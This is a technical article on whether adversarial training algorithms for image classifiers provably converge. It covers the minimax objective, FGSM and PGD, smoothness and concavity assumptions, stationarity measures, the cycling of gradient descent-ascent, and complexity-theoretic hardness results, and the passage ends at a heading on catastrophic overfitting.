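# Convergence guarantees for adversarial training algorithms

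## What does adversarial training optimise, and what would count as convergence?

Adversarial training is a way of making neural networks resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but that the network gets wrong. For each training image, the training program searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then fits the network to the changed image instead of the original. It repeats this thousands of times.

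Networks trained in the ordinary way have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, it correctly classified 89.39% of unaltered test images, but 0% after a ten-step attack that could change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. Standard adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack to 44.39% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 66.31%.

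### The objective

The formulation in general use comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Take $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a network with weights $w$, and a loss $\ell$ that is large when the network is wrong. Adversarial training tries to solve

$$\min_w \Phi(w), \qquad \Phi(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i,\,w).$$

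Here $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of image $i$, and the constraint means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The set of allowed perturbations is called the perturbation ball. The inner maximisation searches for the worst $\delta_i$ with the weights held fixed, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights. The function $\Phi$, which depends only on the weights, is called the robust loss. If it is close to zero, no allowed perturbation of the training images does much harm, whatever attack produces it.

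The order of the minimum and the maximum matters, because swapping them generally gives a different problem with a different answer. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) describes adversarial training as a sequential game in which one player picks a classifier and the other picks the noise after seeing the classifier.

Both halves of the problem are hard. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so every local minimum is a global one, but neural network losses are not convex in the weights. For example, with two weights in sequence, the loss $(1-w_1w_2)^2$ is zero at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ but 1 halfway between them.

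The inner problem would be easy if the loss were concave in the perturbation $\delta$. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting an attack from many random points in the ball around the same image. The maxima it reached were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped along the line between two of them, which cannot happen if the loss is concave. The network's structure also explains why the loss is not concave. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so these networks are piecewise linear in their input. The usual cross-entropy loss is convex in the network's outputs, so within each linear piece it is convex rather than concave in $\delta$.

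### The attack and the training loop

Since nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, training programs approximate it. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y,w)\big).$$

Every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the loss were linear inside the ball, this single step would maximise it exactly.

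Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\delta^{t},y,w)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ clips every coordinate to the range $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. The method increases the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the ball. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 with $\epsilon=0.3$. On CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 with $\epsilon=8$, on a colour scale of 0 to 255.

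Around either attack runs the same loop:

1. Draw a small random batch of training images.
2. Run the attack on each image at the current weights to get $\delta_i$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images $x_i+\delta_i$, treating the $\delta_i$ as constants, and average over the batch.
4. Move the weights a short way against that gradient, and start again.

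Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* that each attack step needs its own backward pass through the network. With seven attack steps, each update therefore takes about eight passes instead of the one needed in ordinary training. Much of the work on faster algorithms aims to reduce that number.

Step 3 treats the worst perturbation as a constant, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this when the attack finds the exact maximiser and the loss is well-behaved. In practice, neither condition holds for attacks on neural networks.

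Simultaneous gradient descent and ascent is not guaranteed to converge, even with a small step size. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent with a small enough step lowers a smooth loss every time. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this guarantee fails with two players, using the function $f(w,\delta)=w\delta$ with no limits on either variable. A simultaneous step of size $\alpha$ takes $(w,\delta)$ to $(w-\alpha\delta,\ \delta+\alpha w)$. This multiplies the squared distance from the solution at the origin by $1+\alpha^2$, so the iterates spiral outward for any step size.

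### What the proofs assume

A function is smooth, in the sense the proofs use, if its gradient changes at most in proportion to the change in the argument:

$$\|\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v)\|\le L\,\|u-v\|.$$

The constant $L$ limits how quickly the slope can change during a step, and so how long a step can safely be. ReLU breaks the condition because its slope jumps at zero. Seidman and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions exclude ReLU, though the assumptions do allow smoother units such as tanh. In *Semi-Implicit Hybrid Gradient Methods with Application to Adversarial Robustness*, Kim and Seo (2022) call their smoothness assumption "generally false in the deep learning setting" but speculate that it holds approximately or locally during training.

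Strong concavity is a much heavier demand. The loss is $\mu$-strongly concave in the perturbation if, for any two allowed perturbations,

$$f(w,\delta')\le f(w,\delta)+\langle\nabla_\delta f(w,\delta),\,\delta'-\delta\rangle-\frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta'-\delta\|^2 .$$

If the loss is $\mu$-strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning that it curves downward by at least $\mu$ in every direction, there is exactly one worst perturbation. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) shows that this perturbation shifts at most $\kappa=L/\mu$ times as far as the weights do, where $L$ is the smoothness constant of the loss. It also shows that the robust loss is smooth, with constant $2\kappa L$. The minimax problem therefore becomes a smooth minimisation with an inexact gradient. Both constants grow without bound as $\mu$ shrinks towards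 zero.

Without strong concavity, the robust loss can have kinks where the worst perturbation switches from one candidate to another. It is still weakly convex if the loss is smooth. A function is $\rho$-weakly convex if adding $\frac{\rho}{2}\|w\|^2$ makes it convex. When the loss is smooth with constant $L$, the robust loss is $L$-weakly convex, even if the loss is nonconcave in the perturbation. This is because adding $\frac{L}{2}\|w\|^2$ makes the loss convex in $w$ for each fixed $\delta$, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. A weakly convex function can have a kink like that of $|w|$, which points down, but not one like that of $-|w|$.

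The proofs also differ in whether the algorithm uses full or stochastic gradients. A full gradient averages over all $n$ training images, and a stochastic gradient averages over a random batch. If the worst perturbations are computed exactly, the stochastic gradient equals the full one on average, and proofs usually assume that its variance stays below some $\sigma^2$. Practical adversarial training uses batches for both the weights and the perturbations, so a theorem about full gradients covers a different, slower algorithm.

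### How to read a convergence bound

Most of the theorems have the same form, and a few lines of algebra show where it comes from. Suppose the robust loss is smooth with constant $L$, and each update is $w_{k+1}=w_k-\frac{1}{L}\big(\nabla\Phi(w_k)+e_k\big)$, where $e_k$ is the error that an imperfect attack introduces into the gradient. Smoothness then gives

$$\Phi(w_{k+1})\le\Phi(w_k)-\frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla\Phi(w_k)\|^2+\frac{1}{2L}\|e_k\|^2 .$$

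Over $K$ steps the robust loss cannot fall by more than $\Delta$, the gap between its starting value and its minimum. Adding up the inequalities yields

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\|\nabla\Phi(w_k)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2L\Delta}{K}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\|e_k\|^2 .$$

The first term on the right shrinks at a rate of $O(1/K)$ as training goes on. The second term is the error floor, which more training does not lower but a better attack does.

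Random choice of batches adds another kind of error. It averages out over many steps, provided the steps are short, and the usual price is a slower rate. The theorem of Wang and colleagues for their algorithm, Dynamic AT, shows both effects. In the notation used here it reads

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\Phi(w_k)\|^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{K}}+\frac{2L_{w\delta}^2\,c}{\mu}.$$

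The number $c$ bounds the first-order gain that each attack fails to achieve (a quantity called FOSC), and $L_{w\delta}$ measures how strongly the weight gradient reacts to a change in the perturbation. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the first term but does not change the second, which sets a floor on the bound. Weak curvature raises this floor because $\mu$ is in its denominator. If the floor exceeds the squared gradient norm at the start of training, the theorem still holds but does not guarantee any progress.

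Papers state convergence rates in different forms, which makes them easy to compare wrongly. A squared gradient norm that falls like $K^{-1/2}$, a gradient norm that falls like $K^{-1/4}$, and "$O(\tau^{-4})$ steps to reach tolerance $\tau$" are all the same result. At that rate, cutting the gradient norm tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. If the squared norm falls like $1/K$ instead, it takes 100 times as many.

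These bounds also concern an average over the run, so they guarantee that some of the weights visited are nearly stationary, but not which ones. The algorithm that Jin and colleagues analyse therefore returns the weights from a randomly chosen step, but practitioners keep the last weights or the ones that scored best on held-out images.

### Three measures of convergence

So far "stationary" has meant that the gradient of the robust loss is zero. At a kink in the loss, a set of generalised gradients replaces the single gradient, and the weights are stationary if the set contains zero. The size of the smallest element in this set is the most direct measure of convergence, but it behaves well only when the robust loss is differentiable. *A Stochastic GDA Method With Backtracking For Solving Nonconvex Concave Minimax Problems* (2024) gives strong concavity as a sufficient condition for differentiability.

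A second measure looks at weights and perturbation together. Kim and Seo call it the saddle subdifferential norm. With $f$ for the loss and unconstrained weights, it is

$$\|F(w,\delta)\|=\inf_{\gamma\in N(\delta)}\left\|\begin{pmatrix}\nabla_w f(w,\delta)\\ \gamma-\nabla_\delta f(w,\delta)\end{pmatrix}\right\| .$$

The set $N(\delta)$ contains only zero when $\delta$ lies inside the ball. On the boundary it also contains the outward directions, which cancel the part of the attacker's gradient that points out of the ball. The norm is zero at a joint stationary point, where neither side can improve to first order. The norm is easy to compute for a given pair. Razaviyayn and colleagues note that checking stationarity of the robust loss can be intractable, because it requires finding the true worst perturbation.

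The third measure smooths the robust loss before taking its gradient. The Moreau envelope with parameter $\lambda$ is

$$\Phi_\lambda(w)=\min_u\Big\{\Phi(u)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|u-w\|^2\Big\},\qquad \nabla\Phi_\lambda(w)=\frac{w-\hat w}{\lambda},$$

where $\hat w$ is the minimising $u$. For a $\rho$-weakly convex function and $\lambda<1/\rho$, this gradient exists everywhere and varies continuously. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions*, explain what a small value means: the point $\hat w$ lies close by, its loss is no higher, and it has a generalised gradient at least as small. The weights $w$ themselves need not be nearly stationary, but they have a neighbour that is.

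The function $f(w,\delta)=w\delta$, with $\delta$ limited to $[-1,1]$, shows how much the three can differ. The worst perturbation is the sign of $w$, so the robust loss is $|w|$, which is smallest at $w=0$.

- The gradient norm of the robust loss is 1 everywhere except at $w=0$, where the generalised gradients fill the interval $[-1,1]$ and the smallest is 0.
- The joint measure combines $|\delta|$, from the weight side, with $|w|$ if the attacker is inside the interval. At the endpoint that maximises the loss, the attacker's part is zero.
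- Here $L=1$. With the customary $\lambda=\frac{1}{2L}=\frac12$, the gradient norm of the envelope is $2|w|$ up to $|w|=\frac12$ and 1 beyond.

| Point $(w,\delta)$ | Robust loss | Gradient norm of robust loss | Joint measure | Gradient norm of Moreau envelope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.01, 1) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

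At $w=0.01$ the weight is almost optimal, yet the plain gradient norm is the same as at $w=2$. An algorithm could therefore keep approaching the minimum forever without reducing this norm, whereas the envelope measure would reflect its progress. The joint measure also depends on the attacker's current choice, so it can still be 1 at the optimal weight $w=0$.

The example also shows the effect of strong concavity. Subtracting $\frac14\delta^2$ from the loss makes it strongly concave with $\mu=\frac12$. The new robust loss is $w^2$ for $|w|\le\frac12$ and $|w|-\frac14$ beyond, which is the Moreau envelope of the old one. In this case, assuming strong concavity means assuming that the robust loss has no kink.

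When the loss is concave in the perturbation, a guarantee for one measure implies a weaker guarantee for another. Lin and colleagues use a close variant of the joint measure. If the loss is strongly concave, a joint value of $\tau/(2\kappa)$ ensures a robust-loss gradient norm of at most $2\tau$. If it is only concave, a joint value of order $\tau^2$ is needed for an envelope gradient of order $\tau$. Researchers have not settled on a single measure. *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) first bounds the gradient norm of the robust loss, then needs a separate argument for the envelope because recent algorithms in the area use the envelope instead. On the paper's hard, strongly concave examples, the two measures agree up to a constant factor.

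Real networks are not concave in the perturbation, so a joint stationary point can pair a poor classifier with a failed attack. Jin and colleagues give the function $0.2\,w\delta-\cos\delta$, with $w$ in $[-1,1]$ and $\delta$ in $[-2\pi,2\pi]$. Its best weight is $w=0$, where the worst-case perturbation is $\pi$ or $-\pi$, but neither pair is a joint stationary point. The pair $(1,-2.94)$ is one, because $\delta$ is at a local maximum, with a loss of 0.39, and $w$ is at its upper limit and cannot increase further to reduce the loss. The true worst-case loss at $w=1$ is 1.65, and moving $w$ to zero would lower it to 1.

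Convergence in terms of the envelope's gradient doesn't require a perfect attack, only one whose loss is close to the maximum. Jin and colleagues prove, without assuming concavity, that if every attack reaches a loss within $a$ of the true maximum, the expected squared gradient norm of the envelope falls like $1/\sqrt{K}$ to a floor of $4La$. In the $w\delta$ example, if the attack returns $\delta=0$ at $w=0.01$, its loss is 0.01 below the maximum. The weight gradient is then zero and training stops, with a squared envelope gradient of 0.0004, well under the permitted floor of 0.04. The premise is hard to establish for adversarial training, because an attack on a deep network comes with no certificate that its loss is within $a$ of the maximum.

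### What a stationary point leaves open

Even an exact stationary point may be useless as a classifier. If a network of tanh units has every weight and bias at zero, and the training set has ten equally common classes, the network gives each class a probability of 10% for every image, so no perturbation changes its output. The gradients with respect to the weights are also zero. All three measures are then exactly zero, but the robust loss is $\ln 10\approx2.30$ and accuracy is no better than guessing. Something similar happened in practice when Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD. The networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every image, although ordinary training would have given an accurate classifier. Larger networks reached lower robust losses.

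A stationary-point theorem therefore guarantees neither a global minimum nor a low robust loss, and it applies only to the training images. For the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily during training. The network classified 45.8% of evaluation images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, an accuracy that no stationarity bound predicts.

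Reaching a stationary point is a minimal requirement for an optimisation method, but few adversarial training algorithms have been proved to do it. Kim and Seo wrote in 2022 that, to the best of their knowledge, only two earlier algorithms had such a proof: Dynamic AT, which makes its attacks stronger as training proceeds, and You Only Propagate Once (YOPO), which saves computation by reusing most of a backward pass across several attack steps. They listed both under the joint measure, although the original theorems bound the gradient norm of the robust loss. This leaves open whether those two were the only ones and whether the proofs apply to the algorithms that people run.

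## Could any algorithm converge without extra assumptions?

No efficient algorithm can converge for smooth losses in general without extra assumptions. Finding the exact worst perturbation is intractable for some ReLU networks. Finding a joint stationary point is a much weaker goal, but theorists proved in 2026 that no efficient algorithm can achieve it in the worst case either, for problems with the constraints of adversarial training.

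### Finding the worst perturbation

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given ReLU network has an input in one specified range that produces an output in another. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and nobody has found one.

Their proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of $n$ clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Let each variable be a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU unit then checks the clause:

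$$1-\max\big(0,\ 1-(a+b+(1-c))\big).$$

This is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise, so the clauses add up to $n$ exactly when the assignment satisfies them all.

Inputs can also be fractions, which is a problem because setting every variable to ½ makes every clause equal to 1, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. Katz and colleagues add units meant to force the inputs close to 0 or 1, but the condition printed in their appendix also allows ½. Adding the term $|2x_j-1|$ for each of the $k$ variables repairs the argument. Two ReLU units can compute this term, and on $[0,1]$ it reaches its maximum of 1 only at 0 and 1. The total output then reaches $n+k$ somewhere in the cube $[0,1]^k$ if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

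That cube is a perturbation ball of radius ½ around a uniformly grey image. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss increases with the wrong class's score minus the right class's score, so an attack that always found the largest loss in the ball would also solve 3-SAT. This kind of problem is hard even for shallow networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) cites a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer ReLU network ever gives a positive output.

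Exact inner maximisation is NP-hard in the worst case, though it may be easier for networks trained on photographs. A convergence theorem that relies on it assumes a step that no known algorithm can carry out efficiently for every network.

### Gradient steps that go round in circles

The obvious fallback is gradient descent-ascent (GDA), which takes one descent step on the weights for each ascent step on the perturbation, without finding the worst perturbation, until neither step helps. For $f(w,\delta)=w\delta$, the only joint stationary point is the origin. The table shows three versions of GDA on this function, each with step size ½ and starting from $(1,1)$.

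| Step | Simultaneous updates | Alternating updates | Simultaneous, $\delta$ clipped to $[-1,1]$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.25) | (0.5, 1) |
| 2 | (−0.25, 1.75) | (−0.13, 1.19) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1.13, 1.63) | (−0.72, 0.83) | (−0.5, 1) |
| 4 | (−1.94, 1.06) | (−1.13, 0.26) | (−1, 0.75) |
| 5 | (−2.47, 0.09) | (−1.26, −0.37) | (−1.38, 0.25) |
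| 6 | (−2.52, −1.14) | (−1.08, −0.91) | (−1.5, −0.44) |

With simultaneous updates, the iterates spiral outward, as the earlier calculation for this function predicts. With alternating updates, the attacker responds to the new weight instead of the old one, and $w^2+\delta^2-\frac12w\delta$ stays at exactly 1.5, so the iterates go round an ellipse forever. Clipping $\delta$, as adversarial training does, stops the simultaneous updates from spiraling outward, but they still cycle. After 15 steps they are at $(1.02, 1)$, almost back where they started.

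An attacker that fully solved the inner problem would play the sign of $w$, and each update would then move $w$ by ½ towards zero until it was within one step length of zero. The cycling occurs because the algorithm takes only one ascent step for each descent step.

Another remedy is the extragradient method, which takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original point. On $w\delta$ this multiplies the squared distance by $1-\alpha^2+\alpha^4$ per step, or 0.81 for $\alpha=\frac12$, so it converges. But the remedy is fragile. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, add a small term to the same function:

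$$f(w,\delta)=w\delta+0.01\left(\tfrac12\delta^2-\tfrac14\delta^4\right).$$

The origin is still the only joint stationary point. Over one turn around a circle of radius $r$, $\delta^2$ averages $r^2/2$ and $\delta^4$ averages $3r^4/8$. The added term therefore pushes the iterates outward when $r^2$ is below 4/3 and inward when it is above. This creates an attracting cycle that contains no stationary point, and extragradient settles on it as GDA does.

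The theorem of Hsieh and colleagues covers noisy gradients, alternating updates and any fixed number of ascent steps per descent step, as long as the step sizes shrink to zero. In another of their examples, the desirable solution is stable, but an unstable cycle around it repels iterates that approach from outside. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large networks.

They also exclude algorithms that can compute one player's best response, and that exclusion matters in the example above. The robust loss there is a maximum of functions that are linear in $w$, so it is convex, with its minimum at $w=0$. Descent with an exact attack and shrinking steps would find that minimum.

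### What complexity theory rules out

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, were the first to show that, for a broad class of problems, no efficient algorithm avoids the cycles unless a standard conjecture is false. They studied points where neither player can gain more than $\tau$ by moving a distance of at most $r$. Such a point always exists if $r<\sqrt{2\tau/L}$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

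PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its model problem uses a huge graph made of separate lines and loops, in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. There must be one, but following the line can take exponentially many steps, and most theorists believe no efficient shortcut exists in general.

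Daskalakis and colleagues also proved, without relying on any conjecture, that an algorithm that can only query the function's value and gradient at chosen points may need exponentially many queries. Minimisation is far easier, since projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum of a smooth function with values between $-B$ and $B$ in about $BL/\tau$ queries.

The difference again comes from cycles. In minimisation, every improving move lowers the function, so its value measures the algorithm's progress along a path. In a minimax problem, one player's moves lower the value and the other's raise it, so the same values can recur all along a path, and the path can even form a loop. A proof can therefore use a function with a very long path whose local values contain almost no information about where the path ends.

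This theorem does not apply to adversarial training, because of its constraints. It needs a feasible set, in this case a polytope, in which the moves open to one player depend on where the other player is. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, make the role of this coupling plain. Take any vector field $F$ and let

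$$f(x,y)=(x-y)^\top F(x),\qquad |x_i-y_i|\le\Delta \text{ for every } i .$$

The minimising player controls $x$ and the maximising player controls $y$. The gradient in $y$ is $-F(x)$, and the gradient in $x$ is $F(x)$ plus a term proportional to $x-y$, which the constraint keeps small. Both players therefore move along $-F(x)$, and a joint stationary point solves a PPAD-hard equilibrium problem for $F$. Coupled constraints make the problem hard even for functions that are quadratic in $x$ and linear in $y$, a class that is tractable under separate constraints.

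Adversarial training has separate, or "product", constraints, because the perturbation ball does not depend on the weights. If the constraints were coupled, the attacker could, for example, change pixels by more under some weights than under others. For more than five years, nobody knew whether having product constraints made the general problem easier.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that it does not. Finding a joint stationary point is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses freely from a cube. Their construction encodes a logic circuit:

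1. Each node of the circuit has variables belonging to both players. The node reads 1 if the players' values are far apart and 0 if they are close.
2. The gates that a node feeds into also disturb its gradients. The construction makes many copies of the node's variables and gives each copy a different correction. The disturbance grows only logarithmically with the number of copies, so some correction nearly cancels it.
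3. If a node still reads 0 when it should read 1, the players' values there must nearly coincide. This recreates the old coupling, and the point then reveals a solution to a second PPAD-hard problem hidden at that node.

Every joint stationary point therefore solves one hard problem or the other.

Stronger results followed within months. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, removed the dependence on a conjecture by proving that any algorithm that accesses the function only through its values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in a power of the dimension $d$. This holds even if the tolerance shrinks only polynomially in $d$ and the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed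 that PPAD-hardness holds even for quadratic polynomials with no squared terms, in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

Limiting each player to one variable helps only partly. For this case, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) proved in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that deterministic algorithms need on the order of $1/\sqrt\tau$ queries. This rules out algorithms that need about the same number of queries for each extra digit of accuracy, but not algorithms whose total number of queries is polynomial in $1/\tau$.

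Adversarial training has the form the 2026 results require if the weights have upper and lower limits, since the pixel-wise balls around all the training images together make a cube. In that case, no proof that uses only smoothness and separate constraints can guarantee that an algorithm efficiently reaches a jointly stationary point. But the results rely on specially constructed hard functions, and none shows that a network's loss on real images behaves like one of them. The theorems also concern cubes, whereas ordinary training leaves the weights unbounded.

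A convergence proof for adversarial training must therefore assume a property that the hard functions lack, or establish a weaker guarantee. Theorems on multi-step GDA assume concavity, a related condition or nearly perfect attacks. Other work either assumes a weak Minty variational inequality, which roughly means that the update directions point towards some solution, or replaces the worst perturbation with the output of a smooth attack algorithm.

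### What each assumption buys

The standard assumptions restrict the shape of the loss as a function of the perturbation but allow it to be nonconvex in the weights. The rates below come from Lin and colleagues, *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), and *A Retraction-Free Method for Nonsmooth Minimax Optimization over a Compact Manifold* (Aybat, Hu and Deng, 2025). All the rates are for full gradients. As before, $\tau$ is the tolerance and $\kappa=L/\mu$.

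| Loss in the perturbation | Method | Order of steps | Measure of convergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly concave | GDA (Lin and colleagues) | $\kappa^2/\tau^2$ | Gradient of robust loss |
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz | Smoothed GDA on a manifold (Aybat and colleagues) | $\kappa/\tau^2$ | Joint |
| Maximum over a finite list | Smoothed GDA (Zhang and colleagues) | $1/\tau^2$ | Joint |
| Concave | Smoothed GDA (Zhang and colleagues) | $1/\tau^4$ | Joint |
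| Concave | GDA (Lin and colleagues) | $1/\tau^6$ | Gradient of Moreau envelope |

Plain minimisation of a smooth nonconvex function also takes on the order of $1/\tau^2$ steps, so under strong concavity the attacker multiplies the number of steps only by a factor that depends on $\kappa$. The worst perturbation then moves at most $\kappa$ times as far as the weights, so one ascent step per update can track it if the weights move about $\kappa^2$ times more slowly than the perturbation. Curvature also stops the cycling. If $\delta$ is unconstrained, subtracting $\frac14\delta^2$ from $w\delta$ makes simultaneous GDA spiral in to the origin for any step size below ½, though it still cycles at exactly ½.

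If the loss is merely concave, the worst perturbation can jump when the weights barely change. The function $w\delta$ is an example, and the table of iterates shows how GDA with a constant step size behaves on it. The step size must then shrink with the tolerance, which makes convergence much slower. Zhang and colleagues quote $1/\tau^5$ for plain GDA rather than $1/\tau^6$, but at either rate a tenfold improvement in accuracy requires at least 100,000 times as many steps. With random batches, the rates of Lin and colleagues worsen to $\kappa^3/\tau^4$ under strong concavity and $1/\tau^8$ under mere concavity.

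Smoothed GDA recovers much of the loss by tying the weights to a slowly moving anchor $z$. It runs GDA on

$$K(w,z,\delta)=f(w,\delta)+\frac p2\|w-z\|^2,$$

and after each round moves $z$ a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the new weights. With $p>3L$, the added term makes the problem strongly convex in the weights, which damps the oscillation. The anchor has to be very slow for the proof to work. For $L=1$ and $p=4$, the theorem requires $\beta$ to be at most about 0.0002.

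The faster rate applies when the attacker chooses from a fixed, finite list of candidate perturbations. Picking the worst candidate is equivalent to spreading a total weight of 1 over the list to maximise the weighted loss, which is linear in the weights and therefore concave. The $1/\tau^2$ rate also requires that the iterates stay bounded and that, at a solution, every candidate with zero weight has a loss strictly below the maximum. A real perturbation ball contains infinitely many candidates, so a finite list only approximates it.

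Aybat and colleagues confine the weights to a smooth, bounded surface, such as the set of matrices with orthonormal columns. For merely concave losses, their method takes on the order of $1/\tau^4$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Subtracting a quadratic in the perturbation, with a coefficient proportional to $\tau$, reduces this to $1/\tau^3$, but the iterates then converge to a solution of the altered problem, not the original.

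The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which gives their best rate, is the only entry in the table that does not require concavity. For a smooth loss without constraints on the perturbation, it reads

$$\max_{\delta'}f(w,\delta')-f(w,\delta)\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\mu}\,\|\nabla_\delta f(w,\delta)\|^2 .$$

The loss must be at its global maximum wherever its gradient vanishes, so a gradient attack could never get stuck at a lower local maximum. There may still be many worst perturbations, and the loss may still curve upward in places.

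## Does single-step training with FGSM converge?

FGSM training has no general convergence guarantee. The attack solves a linearised version of the inner problem, which can be far from the true one, and networks trained this way sometimes lose all their robustness within one pass through the training set. A convergence theorem exists for very small perturbation balls, but its condition is so strict that ordinary training has the same guarantee.

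### What FGSM training minimises

Close to a training image, the loss is roughly linear in the perturbation:

$$\ell(x+\delta,y,w)\approx\ell(x,y,w)+\langle\nabla_x\ell(x,y,w),\,\delta\rangle .$$

The FGSM step maximises the right-hand side over the ball. Each pixel then contributes $\epsilon$ times the absolute value of its gradient, so the maximum of the linearised loss is

$$\ell(x,y,w)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x,y,w)\|_1 .$$

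If the input gradient varies within the ball, the FGSM step can even lower the loss. Take $f(\delta)=\delta-2\delta^2$ with $\epsilon=1$. The slope at zero is 1, so FGSM jumps to $\delta=1$, where the linear approximation gives a loss of 1 but the actual loss is −1, below the clean loss of 0. The true maximum is 0.125, at $\delta=0.25$. The loss is strongly concave, and FGSM misses the maximum because its step is too long. A gradient ascent step, whose length is proportional to the slope, would land on the maximum with a step size of ¼.

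The guarantees for gradient descent-ascent (GDA) do not carry over to FGSM training, because GDA takes ascent steps proportional to the gradient and continues from the previous perturbation, whereas FGSM starts again from zero and always moves the full allowed distance. Kim and Seo classify FGSM training as a form of GDA but list no convergence result for it.

The weight update adds a second mismatch. Write $\delta_F$ for the FGSM perturbation. Where no pixel's gradient is zero, the linearised maximum has the weight gradient

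$$\nabla_w\ell(x,y,w)+\nabla^2_{wx}\ell(x,y,w)\,\delta_F ,$$

but the training program uses $\nabla_w\ell(x+\delta_F,y,w)$. The two agree only to first order in $\delta_F$. The update is not the gradient of the robust loss either, unless $\delta_F$ happens to be a worst perturbation. It is the gradient of $\ell(x+\delta_F(w),y,w)$, the loss at the FGSM point, because a small enough change in the weights leaves the signs alone. That function jumps whenever a pixel's gradient changes sign, and the usual descent argument fails at a jump. (Fast-BAT, a later method, changes the inner problem to get round this.)

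FGSM training can therefore converge to the wrong place. Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain*, give the function $f(w,\delta)=w\delta-\frac13\delta^3$ with $|\delta|\le2$, which makes a good test of FGSM:

- The robust loss is smallest at $w=1$, where it equals 2/3.
- The slope in $\delta$ at zero is $w$, so FGSM picks $\delta=2$ for positive $w$ and $\delta=-2$ for negative $w$. Either way, the update pushes $w$ towards zero.
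- With suitably shrinking steps, $w$ converges to 0, the minimum of the linearised maximum $2|w|$.
- The robust loss at $w=0$ is 8/3 and has slope −2, so this point is not stationary.

The loss at the FGSM point jumps there too, from about −8/3 just above $w=0$ to about 8/3 just below it.

### Catastrophic overfitting

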